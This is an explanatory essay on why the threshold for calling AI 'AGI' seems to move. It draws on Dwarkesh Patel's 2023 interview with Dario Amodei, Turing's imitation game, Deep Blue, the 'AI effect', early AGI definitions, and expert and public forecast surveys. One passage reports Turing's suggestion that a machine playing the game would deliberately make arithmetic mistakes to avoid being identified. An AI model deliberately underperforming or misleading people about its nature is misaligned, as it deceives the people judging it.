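# AI milestones expected in 2018 and the abilities of Claude 2 in 2023: why the threshold for AGI moves

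## The question put to Anthropic's chief executive in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human mental ability, but definitions differ. Observers also differ on the threshold, the level of ability at which they would call a system AGI. Some have raised their threshold as AI systems have improved. Critics call this moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard after a system has reached it or come close. Others reply that the old standards proved weaker than anyone expected.

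On 8 August 2023 the Dwarkesh Podcast released *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, a two-hour interview by its host, Dwarkesh Patel. About eighteen minutes in, Patel brought up Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model at the time. He said that if someone had told him in 2018 about a system that could write theorems in the style of Shakespeare and ace standardised tests with open-ended questions, he would have called it AGI, "clearly" something with human-level intelligence. Yet now that such a system existed, he found it just as clear that "we're not at human level", and thought it might take several more generations of models to get there. He asked Amodei what explained the gap between the test results and general intelligence.

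### Models, benchmarks and AGI

Claude 2 is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text. Its makers then adjust it to follow instructions. In the interview, Amodei explained why learning to predict words can teach a model so much. To continue "two plus two equals", it needs some arithmetic. To continue a story in which Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing, it needs some grasp of what Mary still believes. Nobody chooses these skills one by one. Amodei said that as models grow, their average prediction error falls very smoothly, but particular abilities such as arithmetic or programming are much harder to forecast and sometimes appear abruptly.

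A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Standardised exams can serve as benchmarks, though they were written for people. Such an exam is a proxy test. Examiners care little about the particular questions, but set them because a good mark, among people, tends to go with a wider ability that is harder to measure. A machine's good mark may not indicate that wider ability.

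AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a two-decade-old survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" to mean a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of that report's text, and researchers checked it. Surveys often ask experts about a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires a system to outperform people at every task. "General-purpose AI" is a less demanding term than AGI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies it to several existing models and warns readers not to confuse the two.

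Patel spoke of "human level" rather than using any of these definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that the phrase has no fixed reference point. People differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or on a way to combine the results. Saying that Claude 2 was not at human level is vague unless one specifies which humans and which tasks.

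### Amodei's answer

Amodei immediately conceded that he had not foreseen this, and said the outcome had surprised him too. When he first looked at GPT-3, the language model he had worked on at OpenAI, he thought it had more or less grasped the essence of language. In 2020 he wondered whether adding a great deal of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to a model of that generation would be more efficient than continuing to build larger ones. But larger models kept improving, even at language.

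He then recalled a diagram popularized by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end. He put the idiot and Einstein close together because their brains have the same parts, and argued that the chimpanzee's brain differs far more in design from the idiot's than the idiot's does from Einstein's. Scott Alexander applied this to AI in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He wrote that an AI that reached chimpanzee level in 2030 might, for all anyone knew, match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

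The diagram, which Patel did not mention, makes sense of the reaction he imagined. If all minds sit on one line and people occupy a short stretch of it, a machine that does something only a clever person can do must be within that stretch or past it. The rest of human ability should then follow with little or no extra work.

Amodei said that events had turned out differently, and his account contains two claims. The first is that the human range is broad. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence of this from games. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a modest amateur's rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, concedes that most of its examples are board games. But a broad range does not by itself explain what puzzled Patel, which was that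 a machine could look brilliant on exams and still fall short. A machine partway along a single wide scale would perform like a middling human at everything.

Amodei's other claim, that models do not enter the human range at the same place or time for different tasks, does answer Patel. Amodei said they could write a sonnet in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, which he could not do himself. He thought they might already be superhuman, or close to it, at constrained writing, such as a page without the letter E. But he said they were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems, with "really dumb mistakes", and lacked any broad capacity to correct their errors or carry out a long task. Patel's own example, a theorem in the style of Shakespeare, therefore combined a style the models of 2023 could imitate well with the kind of proof they did badly.

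Amodei concluded that "intelligence isn't a spectrum", but immediately added that, to the extent that it is one, the spectrum is wide. He would not have expected this ten years earlier. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the same point against the familiar charts that show intelligence rising exponentially, because without a single ordering of minds there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis.

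Patel had introduced his puzzle as something that "would have been hard to see" in 2018, but people had already seen parts of it by then. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky in 2006 that Einstein belonged far to the right of the diagram. In *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay of 23 May 2008, a reader complained that the essay exaggerated the distance between people and apes relative to the distance between clever and dull people. Alexander came closest to what Amodei would say. In an August 2017 post that drew 275 comments, he suggested that self-driving cars were already much better than people at split-second reactions and much worse at coping with ice or a stray animal, so that they only averaged out to somewhere in the human range. He was not fully satisfied with this explanation, because he found it surprising that such uneven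 mixtures of ability should land in the human range so often.

### Several thresholds instead of one

Patel next asked what salary Claude would earn as an employee of Anthropic. Amodei answered that it felt like an intern in most areas, better than an intern in some, and like a "savant" in a few, where it was possibly ahead of anyone at the company. He still thought the comparison awkward, because chatbots are built to answer one question or a few and, unlike an employee, have no long life of experience to draw on.

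Asked when something "kind of human level" would arrive, he said it depended on the threshold. The nearest was a model that would seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He thought this could happen in two or three years, unless companies or governments slowed things down for safety reasons. He said that models at that point might not yet be able to take over most AI research, seriously change how the economy works, or threaten human existence. Those thresholds could come at various later times, and he called the picture after the first one "murky", though earlier in the interview he had guessed that all of them would fall within a few years.

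Patel found it odd that a system that could pass for an educated person in conversation would not be able to replace people at work. Amodei gave two reasons. First, being better than the average person may not help much where the work depends on experts. To speed up AI research, for example, a system has to help the thousand people who are best at it. Second, firms take time to fit a new tool into their routines, so a chatbot that can in principle do a customer-service task is still far from being used by 100,000 people.

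### What can move

If a person who would once have called a system AGI now declines to, her criterion for AGI may have changed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel defined AGI as something like the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition is far more specific than the "human level" of 2023. It may also be more demanding, but the earlier phrase is too vague for anyone to be sure.

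Her criterion may equally have stayed put while she changed her mind about what a test shows. She wanted human-level intelligence all along; she used to think that an open-ended exam would reveal it, and now she doesn't. Read literally, Patel's remark of 2023 is a case of this kind. He used the same words, human level, for what he would have concluded in 2018 and for what he now denied. A doctor who stops trusting a blood test has not changed her idea of the disease, and "moving the goalposts" is a poor description of what she has done. (Whether she was right to stop trusting it is another matter.)

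The forecast date is the year in which she expects a system to meet her criterion. It can move while the criterion and the reading of the tests stay fixed, for instance because investment grows faster than she expected. It can also appear to move when only the definition has changed. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answers in a 2023 survey of AI researchers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines. Anyone comparing AGI forecasts from different years has to check first that they use the same definition.

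### What Patel remembered

Patel's remark is weak evidence of what people expected in 2018. In 2023 he was saying what he would have said five years earlier, and he pointed to nothing he had written at the time.

The imagined test is also easy to pass. Patel pictured someone telling him about Claude 2, and a listener tends to fill the gaps in such a description. People who ace hard exams can usually also keep track of a long task and notice silly mistakes, so a listener in 2018 would probably have assumed that Claude 2 could too. The listener might have reached a different verdict after using Claude 2 for an afternoon. Patel also drew up his list of feats in 2023, from things that models could do by then. Someone naming the decisive tests in 2018 might have chosen others.

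A later remark by Patel gives further reason for caution. In December 2025 he wrote that if someone had shown him Gemini 3, a recent Google model, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. That is well below the 95% in his 2023 remark, so the two remarks together imply, strangely, that a description of Claude 2 would have impressed him more in 2018 than seeing a far stronger model would have in 2020. His views may have sobered between those years, but more likely neither remark is a precise report of what he believed.

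Patel's later recollection of Amodei's 2023 prediction differs from the transcript. When he interviewed Amodei again in early 2026, for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel credited him with correctly predicting systems that, after an hour's talk, would be "hard to tell apart" from a generally well-educated person. In 2023 Amodei had been less definite about the timing (it "could happen in two or three years"), and he had spoken of a model that seemed basically like an educated person, which is a lower bar than one that people struggle to tell from a human. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, objected that telling the two apart is very easy, but granted that on most topics an hour with the model is at least as good as an hour with the person. By that assessment, Amodei's original prediction roughly came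 true, although Patel's version of it did not.

Patel added that he still felt unsatisfied, because he had privately expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him against that inference in 2023, and in 2026 he too said he did not believe "we're basically at AGI".

Amodei's estimate of August 2023 is a dated record, meaning a forecast or criterion published before the result was known. It is vague, but it has a window of roughly August 2025 to August 2026 and a wording that others can hold him to. Patel's verdict of 2018 has no such window or wording, and even if he remembered it perfectly, it would show only what one person thought. Whether a description of Claude 2 would have sounded like AGI to people in 2018 depends on which tasks they had already named as signs of AGI and what they had said success at those tasks would prove.

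## Tasks once thought to need general intelligence, 1950 to 2016

By 2018 people had been naming tasks of this kind for almost seventy years, and machines had already done several of them.

### What Turing claimed for his test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed a game in its place. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to cause a wrong guess. A machine then takes over the man's part. Turing, a British mathematician and computing pioneer, asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. (In the version that most people now mean by "the Turing test", the judge simply has to tell a machine from a person.)

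The questions may cover almost anything. Turing's examples include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a move in a chess endgame, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His sample answer to the sum is 100 too low. The error may be deliberate, because he says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified by its perfect accuracy.

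Alan Turing made only limited claims for his imitation game. He granted that a machine might lose because it thought in a way quite unlike a person's, so a failure would prove little, but this objection would not matter if a machine played well. He considered the question of whether such a machine would really think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also predicted, without proposing it as a pass mark, that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

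Turing imagined critics who would accept everything machines had done so far but insist that no machine would ever do X, such as have a sense of humour or learn from experience. He wrote that explaining how a machine could do X seldom helps, because people then find the method "really rather base". Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, quotes a similar remark from 1948 that one man may consider a thing intelligent and another not, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. In a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), Turing said that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work". Writers now use the name "AI effect" for the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has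 it.

Proudfoot thinks these remarks contain a theory of what intelligence is. On her reading, intelligence resembles colour. A thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, and a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. Experts in AI do not count as average. If she is right, a programmer who reads the code and no longer finds the machine intelligent has merely become an unsuitable judge. Others read Turing's game as a way to gather evidence about a machine's inner processes. In that case, learning how the program works should change one's mind.

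### Chess

Chess was the favourite test of intelligence for decades. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), the computer-chess researcher recalls that people saw chess as the real test of human intellect. In Turing's first version of the imitation game, in 1948, a weak chess player had to guess whether the opponent was another weak player or someone working through a set of rules by hand.

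*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) prints an address that Herbert Simon gave at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and a computer would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Simon admitted that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". One was the theorem-prover he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, and a few others could play rudimentary chess.

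The chess forecast was off by thirty years, but Simon and Newell had not said that a chess champion would possess general intelligence. They predicted general intelligence separately and without a date, saying that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would match the range of the human mind. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), Simon supplied a date in 1960, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

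In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the only programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. If asked to play, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He offered this as one of ten "Questions and Speculations" and warned that his opinions might change. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he found the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he adds that hindsight may be deceiving him.

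Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, the subject of Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*. It won mainly by search. It generated its own possible moves, Kasparov's possible replies, its answers to those, and so on, at well over a hundred million positions a second. A formula that IBM's team had tuned with the help of grandmasters scored the position at the end of each line on such things as material and the safety of the king. The program then worked backwards, assuming at each turn that Kasparov would pick the reply that was worst for Deep Blue, and played the move with the best resulting score. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

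Hofstadter's speculation about what chess shows was therefore wrong. One could still keep the claim that only a general intelligence beats everyone at chess by concluding that Deep Blue was one, but hardly anyone did this rather than drop the claim. Dropping it does not look like moving the goalposts, at least in Hofstadter's case, because his dialogue had already described what he took general intelligence to look like, and Deep Blue fell short of that description.

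His later comments in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* go further. He grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", since we learn nothing from the machine about how people play or how Kasparov sees a board. His objection is about the purpose of AI research, and it would apply equally to a machine that outperformed people at everything using methods unlike theirs.

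According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and that the true test of a computer's intelligence is the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. Turing's paper quotes the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson making a similar demand in 1949, for a sonnet or a concerto. Bringsjord's reason for rejecting chess is less convincing, because everything a digital computer does consists of mathematical operations, and that would include writing a fine novel. Chess was also just as reducible in 1957 as in 1997, so anyone who had treated it as decisive and raised this objection only after Kasparov lost was changing the standard late.

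### The inference behind "AI-complete"

Computer scientists call a task "AI-complete" if they think a machine would need general, human-level intelligence to do it. They modelled the term on "NP-complete", which describes a class of mathematical problems where a fast method for solving any one would yield a fast method for all the others. Calling translation AI-complete, for instance, implies that a machine able to translate as well as a good human translator could also do any other mental task that people can.

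People usually reason that because they use general intelligence to do a task, and nobody can think of another way to do it, anything that does the task must have general intelligence. The second premise is weak because it may reflect the limits of our imagination more than the nature of the task. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, finds an anomaly in this definition, because machines turned out to do many of these things without intelligence.

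Turing had noticed a similar mistake in how people judged machines. People who had seen only crude machines concluded that all machines must be crude, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English. Inferring from human players that chess takes a general mind is also a mistake, because it generalizes from one species.

Success at a task is stronger evidence of general intelligence for some tasks than for others. Chess has fixed rules and a definite result, so engineers can look for a shortcut and know when they have found one. It is much harder to find a shortcut for satisfying an examiner who may ask about anything and follow up on the answers.

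IQ tests seem to fall somewhere in between. They contain varied questions, and psychologists designed them to measure something general. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe reported on a Perl program that took several of them, using about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It handled only a few common formats, such as finding the missing number in a series like 7, 10, 13, 16, or a suffix that completes several words. To continue a series, it checked for constant differences, constant ratios, squares, cubes and a few other patterns. Its makers gave it the score expected from random guessing on the formats it could not attempt. It still beat the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

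The program was a third-year undergraduate's project that took about a quarter of a semester's work. According to a later account, it was meant to show that ordinary IQ tests are unsuitable for machines. IQ tests are proxies for wider ability, which this program lacked despite its skill at number series. It shows this more clearly than Deep Blue does, because nobody could think that 960 lines of Perl had general intelligence. It also bears more directly on Patel's puzzle about standardised tests, though Claude 2 was a much broader system.

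### ELIZA and the opposite error

Conversation allows fewer shortcuts than other tasks only if the questioner tries to expose them. In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a program called ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA had no model of the things users described. It looked for keywords in what they typed, swapped the pronouns, and returned much of the sentence as a question or an invitation to continue. When a user wrote "my boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA replied "your boyfriend made you come here."

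Users confided in ELIZA, and some thought it understood them. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that very short exposure to the program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others have doubted that the users were deluded. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that some people tried hard to trip the program up, but many more avoided questions that would confuse it because they wanted to keep the illusion going. Weizenbaum also told a story about a secretary who took the program seriously. His daughter Miriam objected to it because she thought he had missed how much the woman needed an outlet for her feelings.

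ELIZA's success showed that a simple program can convince a cooperative audience. Later contests had the same weakness. Hernández-Orallo describes the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test held from 1991, and a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London. He says the 2014 results were not significantly different from earlier ones, or even from ELIZA's fifty years before, and calls the publicity "preposterous". The organisers had declared a pass because a chatbot fooled about a third of the judges, but that threshold came from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, which was never a pass mark.

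### Three complaints about the AI effect

Researchers whose programs worked often felt that they got too little credit. In *Adages and Coinages*, the computer scientist Tesler says he coined the best-known complaint in about 1970, a date he gave from memory decades later. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", and Hofstadter printed it in roughly that form, but Tesler says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about the concept of intelligence, while the familiar one could be only about the name of a research field. He suggested that many people cannot accept that a machine or an animal has any intelligence because they define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence.

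In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, calls it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, remarked in Jennifer Kahn's article "It's Alive" (*Wired*, March 2002) that once researchers understand how a piece of intelligence works, people dismiss it as just computation. Turing had said almost exactly this on the radio fifty years earlier.

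Letter recognition fits all of these complaints rather well. In the 1957 address, Simon offered a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A as evidence that machines could learn. Half a century later, reading printed text was a routine feature of office software, and few people thought of it as intelligent. Still, Tesler, McCorduck and Brooks were reporting impressions from long experience, and none of them counted how often people changed their minds or asked why. Their remarks also leave open whether the reclassified tasks had needed intelligence in the first place. (Psychologists have since run experiments on this.)

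### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers overestimated their progress because of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that all work on computer intelligence lies on a continuum with AI at its far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle would always turn out to be common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

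Mitchell gives later examples. Admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company called it "a first step into cognitive systems". When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the leading Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, its makers described Go as one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell asks who finds it challenging, and repeats the psychologist Gary Marcus's suggestion that charades, which most families can play, would be far harder for a machine.

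The AI effect and the first-step fallacy can both occur in reactions to the same program. People may have been too quick to dismiss Deep Blue as mere calculation and also too quick to see in it the beginnings of a general mind. Dreyfus's charge gives no way to recognise a real first step, so anyone who uses it to reject every advance will also reject one that does lead toward general intelligence. Mitchell's list ends with GPT-3, which people had called a step toward general intelligence. That example now looks weaker than the others, because larger models of the same kind went on to do much that GPT-3 could not, whereas Deep Blue's methods led to little beyond better chess. Dreyfus was also sometimes wrong about particular tasks. According to The Wilson Quarterly, he wrote in 1992 that formidable chess computers would remain science fiction forever.

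### What the first users of "AGI" meant by it

The term AGI came into use partly because programs like Deep Blue had made "AI" sound narrow. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

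Gubrud's paper attracted little notice. The term "artificial general intelligence" spread after Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher looking for a book title. In that book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin loosely described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous control that can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. The same year, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence itself as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Gubrud's definition is the most demanding of the three. Goertzel and Pennachin did not require systems to match people at everything, and Legg and Hutter's definition is a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI.

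In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher who preferred the phrase "human-level AI", proposed replacing the Turing test with something easier to check. His "employment test" would require programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson saw that engineers might automate the jobs one by one with special-purpose programs, and argued for building general systems that could be taught a job, as people are.

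None of these definitions mentions a game or an exam, so someone who held one of them in 2018 could later stop trusting exam results without changing the definition. The employment standard is much older than language models. Simon was using a version of it in 1960. Patel's definition of December 2025, the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, is essentially Nilsson's measure with a percentage added and physical work left out.

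## What experts and the public expected between 2016 and 2020

The most detailed record of what specialists expected in these years is a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Grace and colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. People with strong views may be keener to answer such a survey, so the invitation did not mention its subject. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Although the respondents knew machine learning, a third said they had given little or very little thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

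### One standard, two dates

Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They wanted to capture what people usually call human-level or general AI, but knowingly chose a stricter definition than an earlier survey, which required only that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Under the 2016 definition, a machine that outperformed human workers at every task except repairing roofs would not count.

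Each respondent gave three figures, either the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing or the chance that it would exist in 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's figures and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, after nine years, and a 50% chance by 2061, after 45 years. Elsewhere in the paper they give 2057, apparently the median respondent's answer. Respondents disagreed widely. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

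Some respondents got a differently worded question, which asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can. Their average forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2138, 122 years after the survey.

The date for full automation should not be later than the date for HLMI. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so once it exists, all occupations can be automated. Yet the respondents put full automation 77 years after HLMI. Sarma and colleagues mention, for the later survey, that firms need time to deploy the machines, but this cannot explain the gap because the 2016 wording concerns only what people could build.

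More likely, respondents pictured different things when they read "every task" and "every occupation". A researcher who thinks of tasks may picture a problem from a machine-learning paper, while one who thinks of occupations may picture a nurse's whole working day. Respondents did much the same with the job they knew best, AI research. They expected it to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, although HLMI as defined would include it. In 2016, an expert's date for human-level AI depended heavily on whether the question mentioned tasks or jobs.

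### The milestones and their dates

Grace and colleagues also asked when each of 32 narrower tasks, or milestones, would become "feasible", putting each task to a random subset of at least 24 people. They do not define the word in the paper, but their wording on occupations suggests that a task is feasible once somebody could build a machine that does it, even if nobody sells or uses one.

They described the tasks themselves much more exactly. These are the main ones on language, with two on mathematics for comparison:

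| Task | What the machine has to do | Median estimate, in years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | Answer anything easy to look up online, better than an expert with internet access | 7.2 |
| Translation | Translate most kinds of text about as well as a fluent speaker of both languages with no training as a translator | 8 |
| Simple code | Write short, readable Python for algorithms such as sorting a list, given a specification and some examples | 8.2 |
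| Telephone banking | Serve customers as well as human operators do, without annoying them more | 8.2 |
| School essay | Write a history essay that earns high grades and gets past plagiarism detectors | 9.6 |
| Open-ended factual questions | Explain, for example, why the lights dim when the microwave is on | 9.8 |
| Questions without a definite answer | Give a good answer on, for example, what causes the demographic transition | 10 |
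| Bestseller | Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* list | 33 |
| Putnam competition | Match the best human entrants in a contest for young mathematicians | 33.8 |
| Mathematical research | Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 43.4 |

Patel spoke to Amodei in August 2023, a little over seven years later. These medians placed only the simple factual questions at about that time, and good school essays more than two years after it.

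The respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. They expected the milestone for the video game Angry Birds in three years, and AI that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in 5.6 years, earlier than any language task in the table. Their forecast for writing a bestseller was 23 years later than for writing a school essay. That gap is understandable, because a school essay has a set question and a familiar form, while a bestseller has to hold many readers' attention for hours.

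The predicted dates run from 2019 to about 2059. The researchers surveyed in 2016 already expected machines to reach human level at different tasks decades apart, which is something like the unevenness that later surprised Amodei. This does not quite contradict Yudkowsky's diagram, because the respondents may have had a separate program in mind for each task, and Grace and colleagues called the milestones "narrow".

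### The American public in June 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the expert survey, asked the American public a similar question. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*, the polling firm YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can do almost all tasks that matter to today's economy better than the median person at each. One example was asking subtle common-sense questions, as a travel agent would. The definition excluded tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service.

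The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Among the 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering, the median for 2028 was slightly lower, at 50%. Zhang and Dafoe also averaged the public's answers using the method Grace and colleagues had used for experts. On that measure, Americans expected a 50% chance by 2026, and the experts by 2061.

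An easier definition may account for part of this difference. Zhang and Dafoe doubt it, because they say they got similar results with the experts' definition in a pilot survey in July 2017. But the wording they print from the pilot describes systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is far less than outperforming everyone at every task, so the pilot does not rule out this explanation. A study by Toby Walsh, which they also cite, is better evidence that the public really was more optimistic. His median AI expert gave even odds by 2061, and the median reader of a news article about AI gave them by 2039.

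People may also answer near 50% because they don't know, so the figure for 2028 may be weaker evidence of belief than it seems. If it does reflect belief, many Americans in 2018 thought HLMI was about as likely as not within a decade. A glowing description of Claude 2 might then have convinced them that it had come early, but nobody asked them what they would accept as proof.

### Ford's interviews and OpenAI's Charter

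Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI between February and August 2018 for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had developed the neural networks behind the recent advances, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Ford asked each for the year by which there was a 50% chance that human-level AI would exist. Five declined to guess. The other 18 named years from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099, and only four chose a year before 2068.

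Many of the guesses are round numbers. Three people said 50 years, three said 100 and two said 150, so they were probably expressing a sense of great distance rather than calculating a date. Ford noted that his average was more pessimistic than other surveys, most of which clustered between 2040 and 2050. He treated human-level AI and AGI as the same thing but did not specify a test for either in his question, so interviewees who named the same year might still have disagreed about whether a given machine qualified.

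Only two people let Ford publish their guesses under their names. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks calls Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expects machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and states that the timeline "remains uncertain". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the new Charter on 10 April 2018. OpenAI's standard is lower than that of Grace and colleagues in one respect, because it requires machines to outperform humans at most economically valuable work rather than at every task. It is also more explicit about autonomy, which rules out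 a chatbot that needs a person to set each question and catch its mistakes, even if it does well in exams.

The OpenAI Charter's definition was ambiguous, though. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most pay, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Two people could accept this definition in 2018, never change their minds about it, and still disagree about whether a particular system was AGI.

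### Brooks's predictions and how he marks them

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. For each event he gave a year by which it would happen, a year before which it would not happen, or the label "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes the original wording and dates beside his later comments.

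Brooks measured progress towards human-level AI by comparing AI systems with animals and children. He did not expect an AI system "at the level of a mouse" before 2030, by which he meant one with a continuing existence in which each day differs from the last. He did not expect a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He did not expect to live to see a robot that understood people's existence as a six-year-old does.

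He already thought little of the Turing test. He predicted that the press and researchers would stop treating it as a valid measure of progress, though no earlier than 2022, and added "I wish, I really wish". He wrote this almost five years before the release of ChatGPT, so his low opinion of the test was not a reaction to how well ChatGPT did on it.

Brooks made one prediction about language in 2018. He expected a conversational agent that kept long-term context and did not easily fall into repetitive patterns to be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and deployed in 2025. In January 2024 he judged that half of this had happened. ChatGPT avoided repetitive patterns, but it had no lasting memory beyond the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 he wrote "I was too optimistic", because a coherent agent would need some memory of past episodes and probably a model that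 keeps updating. Others might judge the prediction more generously, since it did not specify how much memory "long term context" required.

He had also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He now counts large language models as that thing, but admits he had no idea in 2018 that it would be them. The date is impressive, but language models are a product of deep learning, so it is debatable whether they are "beyond" it.

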